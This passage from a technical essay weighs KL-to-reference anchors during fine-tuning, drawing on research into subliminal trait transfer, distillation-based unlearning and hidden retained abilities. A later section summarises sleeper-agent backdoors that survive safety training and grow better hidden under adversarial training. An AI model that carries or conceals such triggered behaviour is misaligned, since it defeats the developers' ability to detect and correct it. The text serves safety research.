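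The student may also show the trait only in the context used in training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher biased toward wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The best student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt, up from 8.9% originally, and 12.9% of the time without it.

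Finally, the matched outputs may reveal little about the behaviour in question. Zhang and Chen mainly study simulated quantum networks, but they also tested ordinary ones. They trained a network on digits and clothing, then trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A student that started from the original network was trained to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a very narrow network, with four hidden units, the student made the swap at 41% of the teacher's rate. In small convolutional networks, which process images with local filters, it made practically no swaps. Wider versions of the narrow network also transmitted less. Matching ordinary outputs therefore does not guarantee that unseen behaviour will carry over, even when the student and teacher start from the same network.

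### From distillation to anchors

An anchored model begins as an exact copy of the reference, which acts as its teacher and stays fixed while the model's weights change. In subliminal learning, the teacher has already been trained away from the shared starting weights before the student begins training.

On the first step, the trained model and the reference agree on every input, so their KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and the anchor has no gradient. After training moves the weights by a small amount d, the anchor's gradient is approximately λFd, where λ is the anchor's coefficient and F is the Fisher matrix for the anchor inputs. A step on the anchor alone, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −ηλFd. The dot product of this change with d is −ηλ · dᵀFd, which cannot be positive. A small enough step therefore brings the weights closer to the reference, unless d has no first-order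 effect on the anchored outputs.

Training on the anchor can bring the weights closer to the reference while making some behaviours drift further from it. Suppose the output on the anchor inputs is the sum of two weights, and further training has raised the first by 3 and lowered the second by 1. The output is now 2 too high. Gradient descent on the anchor lowers both weights equally until the output matches the reference, leaving changes of +2 and −2. The weights are closer to the reference than before, and a behaviour that depends only on the first weight has recovered a third of its drift, but one that depends only on the second is now twice as far from the reference as it was before the correction.

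The argument for anchors therefore combines steps with different degrees of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The anchor has no gradient at the start | Proved |
| After a small drift, a small plain gradient step on the anchor cannot lead away from the reference | Proved to leading order |
| Imitation on unrelated inputs can change behaviour elsewhere | Tested in subliminal learning |
| Imitating the reference tends to restore unseen behaviour after drift | Inferred, with no guarantee for any particular behaviour |
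| This effect is strong enough to resist continuing training on a new task | Inferred, and likely to vary with the task and inputs |

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues resembles training with the KL-to-reference term. The student continued the openings of documents from a public text collection, and training reduced the reverse KL between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's. The student still acquired the preference, although the researchers had screened out text that mentioned the target animal or associated words. To test an anchor, one would instead take a model that has acquired a preference and train it to match its unbiased ancestor on unrelated text. Kaczér and colleagues mixed the original model's answers to general prompts into training, but they tested whether this prevented a change, not whether it could undo one.

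Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed a temporary output anchor and reported that it suppressed unwanted traits in small language models. Kitkana and Arora tested it in the digit experiment. They penalised KL from the starting model on the spare outputs, keeping the penalty at full strength for the first of five passes through the data and then fading it to zero. The anchor mostly delayed the student's learning of digit recognition, and final accuracy was still 49%, compared with 55% without it. This was a difficult test because the anchor and the distillation loss pulled the same outputs in opposite directions.

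### Suppressed abilities

A model may also retain an ability that its outputs no longer show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the KL was nearly zero and the model appeared, from its outputs, to have forgotten Korean.

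When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, however, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle. They also trained a student from random weights to match the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared when the hidden ability was multiplication and division. Poor coverage cannot explain these results, because the matching had included the material that the model was supposed to forget. The bilingual model's weights must have retained something useful that its outputs did not reveal.

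Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with models treated with standard unlearning methods, which suppress an ability by further training. These models also relearned the ability quickly, while fresh students trained on their outputs relearned it much more slowly. The students had acquired the visible behaviour without the hidden ability. This fits subliminal learning, since a student with fresh weights does not share the teacher's starting point.

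Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student at

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where θ are the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its scale. Raising α generally made relearning harder but required more training to restore the wanted abilities. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. The method also made it harder for a Gemma model with two billion weights to relearn hazardous knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they gave it too little training to repair the damage.

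A model can therefore match another's outputs without preserving its latent structure. A low KL shows that two models behave similarly on the inputs compared, but not how easily a little more training would make them behave differently. This may help explain why misalignment returned when models that had learned a narrow task under a KL penalty were trained further without it. A weight anchor would probably preserve more latent structure, since UNDO removed hidden abilities partly by moving the weights a long way. But it would preserve dangerous suppressed abilities along with useful ones. Lee and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of anchor, and relearning speed measures the persistence of capabilities, not dispositions.

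### Choosing anchor inputs for a language model

The new task's prompts are the easiest anchor inputs to get, and they cover changes in how the model approaches that task. They also conflict most with learning, as Kaczér and colleagues found with their OpSwap problems.

When a developer knows which old behaviour to protect, the better choice is stored prompts that elicit it, such as Alssum and colleagues' safety prompts or CoKL's mathematics problems. General prompts are less targeted, but they can cover dispositions the developer has not listed, and they conflict less with the new task.

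If no suitable prompts are available, the reference model can generate text without a prompt, as in *Forgetting in Language Models*. A behaviour appears in this text only as often as the model produces it unprompted, so a developer would still need targeted prompts to cover rare behaviours well.

Results on subliminal learning suggest that an anchor might need fewer examples than expected. Tang and colleagues found that students trained repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts acquired about 90% as much of a single broad preference as students trained on 20,000. Anchoring a model's whole range of habits may require more variety. Li and colleagues report that random noise transmits digit recognition better than structured images do, because noise exercises more of the network's features. Their result is for small image classifiers with spare outputs, but it suggests choosing varied inputs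 over many similar ones.

The anchor can also compare more or fewer output probabilities at each position. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's K most likely next tokens, using forward KL. A preference for bears transferred most strongly when K was between 5 and 30, and less strongly when they used the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With K at 10, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. The training text did not mention the target animal, so much of the preference must have passed through the probabilities of words that the student did not write. An anchor based only on the sampled tokens might miss some of this information.

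These experiments use different models, losses and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the possible anchor inputs. For a known disposition, Zhang and Chen's method offers a partial check before training. They estimated how much of the weight change behind the trouser–sandal swap was visible, to first order, in the digit outputs. About 11% was visible in the narrow network and almost none in the convolutional networks. A low figure for a proposed set of anchor inputs would suggest that the anchor might not protect that disposition, although the calculation would be demanding for a large language model.

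### Behaviour tied to rare triggers

Some behaviour appears only after a particular cue, which ordinary anchor inputs may never contain. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to pursue a harmful goal. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they hid the behaviour better.

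Nief and colleagues unintentionally produced a milder form of trigger. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At the best setting, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal under that prompt, and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An evaluation using only the default prompt would have missed the preference. Anchor inputs should therefore include the system prompts and conversation formats that people will use.

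Triggered behaviour can persist through further training, which shows that a disposition can remain intact on inputs outside the training data. This is weak evidence that ordinary dispositions will survive too, since refusals in Alssum and colleagues' model did not survive training on school mathematics. Ordinary examples may hardly affect a model's response to a distinctive, deliberately trained trigger, whereas refusals may share more mechanisms with answers to ordinary questions.

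An output anchor would not remove triggered misbehaviour that the reference model already had. The trained model can match the reference exactly on prompts without the trigger and still misbehave when the trigger appears. On prompts that contain the trigger, the anchor would penalise removing the misbehaviour. If the reference misbehaves 99% of the time after the trigger, reducing this to 1% produces a reverse KL of about 4.5 nats. At β = 0.03, the penalty is only 0.135 units of reward. A modest reward for behaving well could therefore outweigh it, but only if the developer had found the trigger and included it in training.
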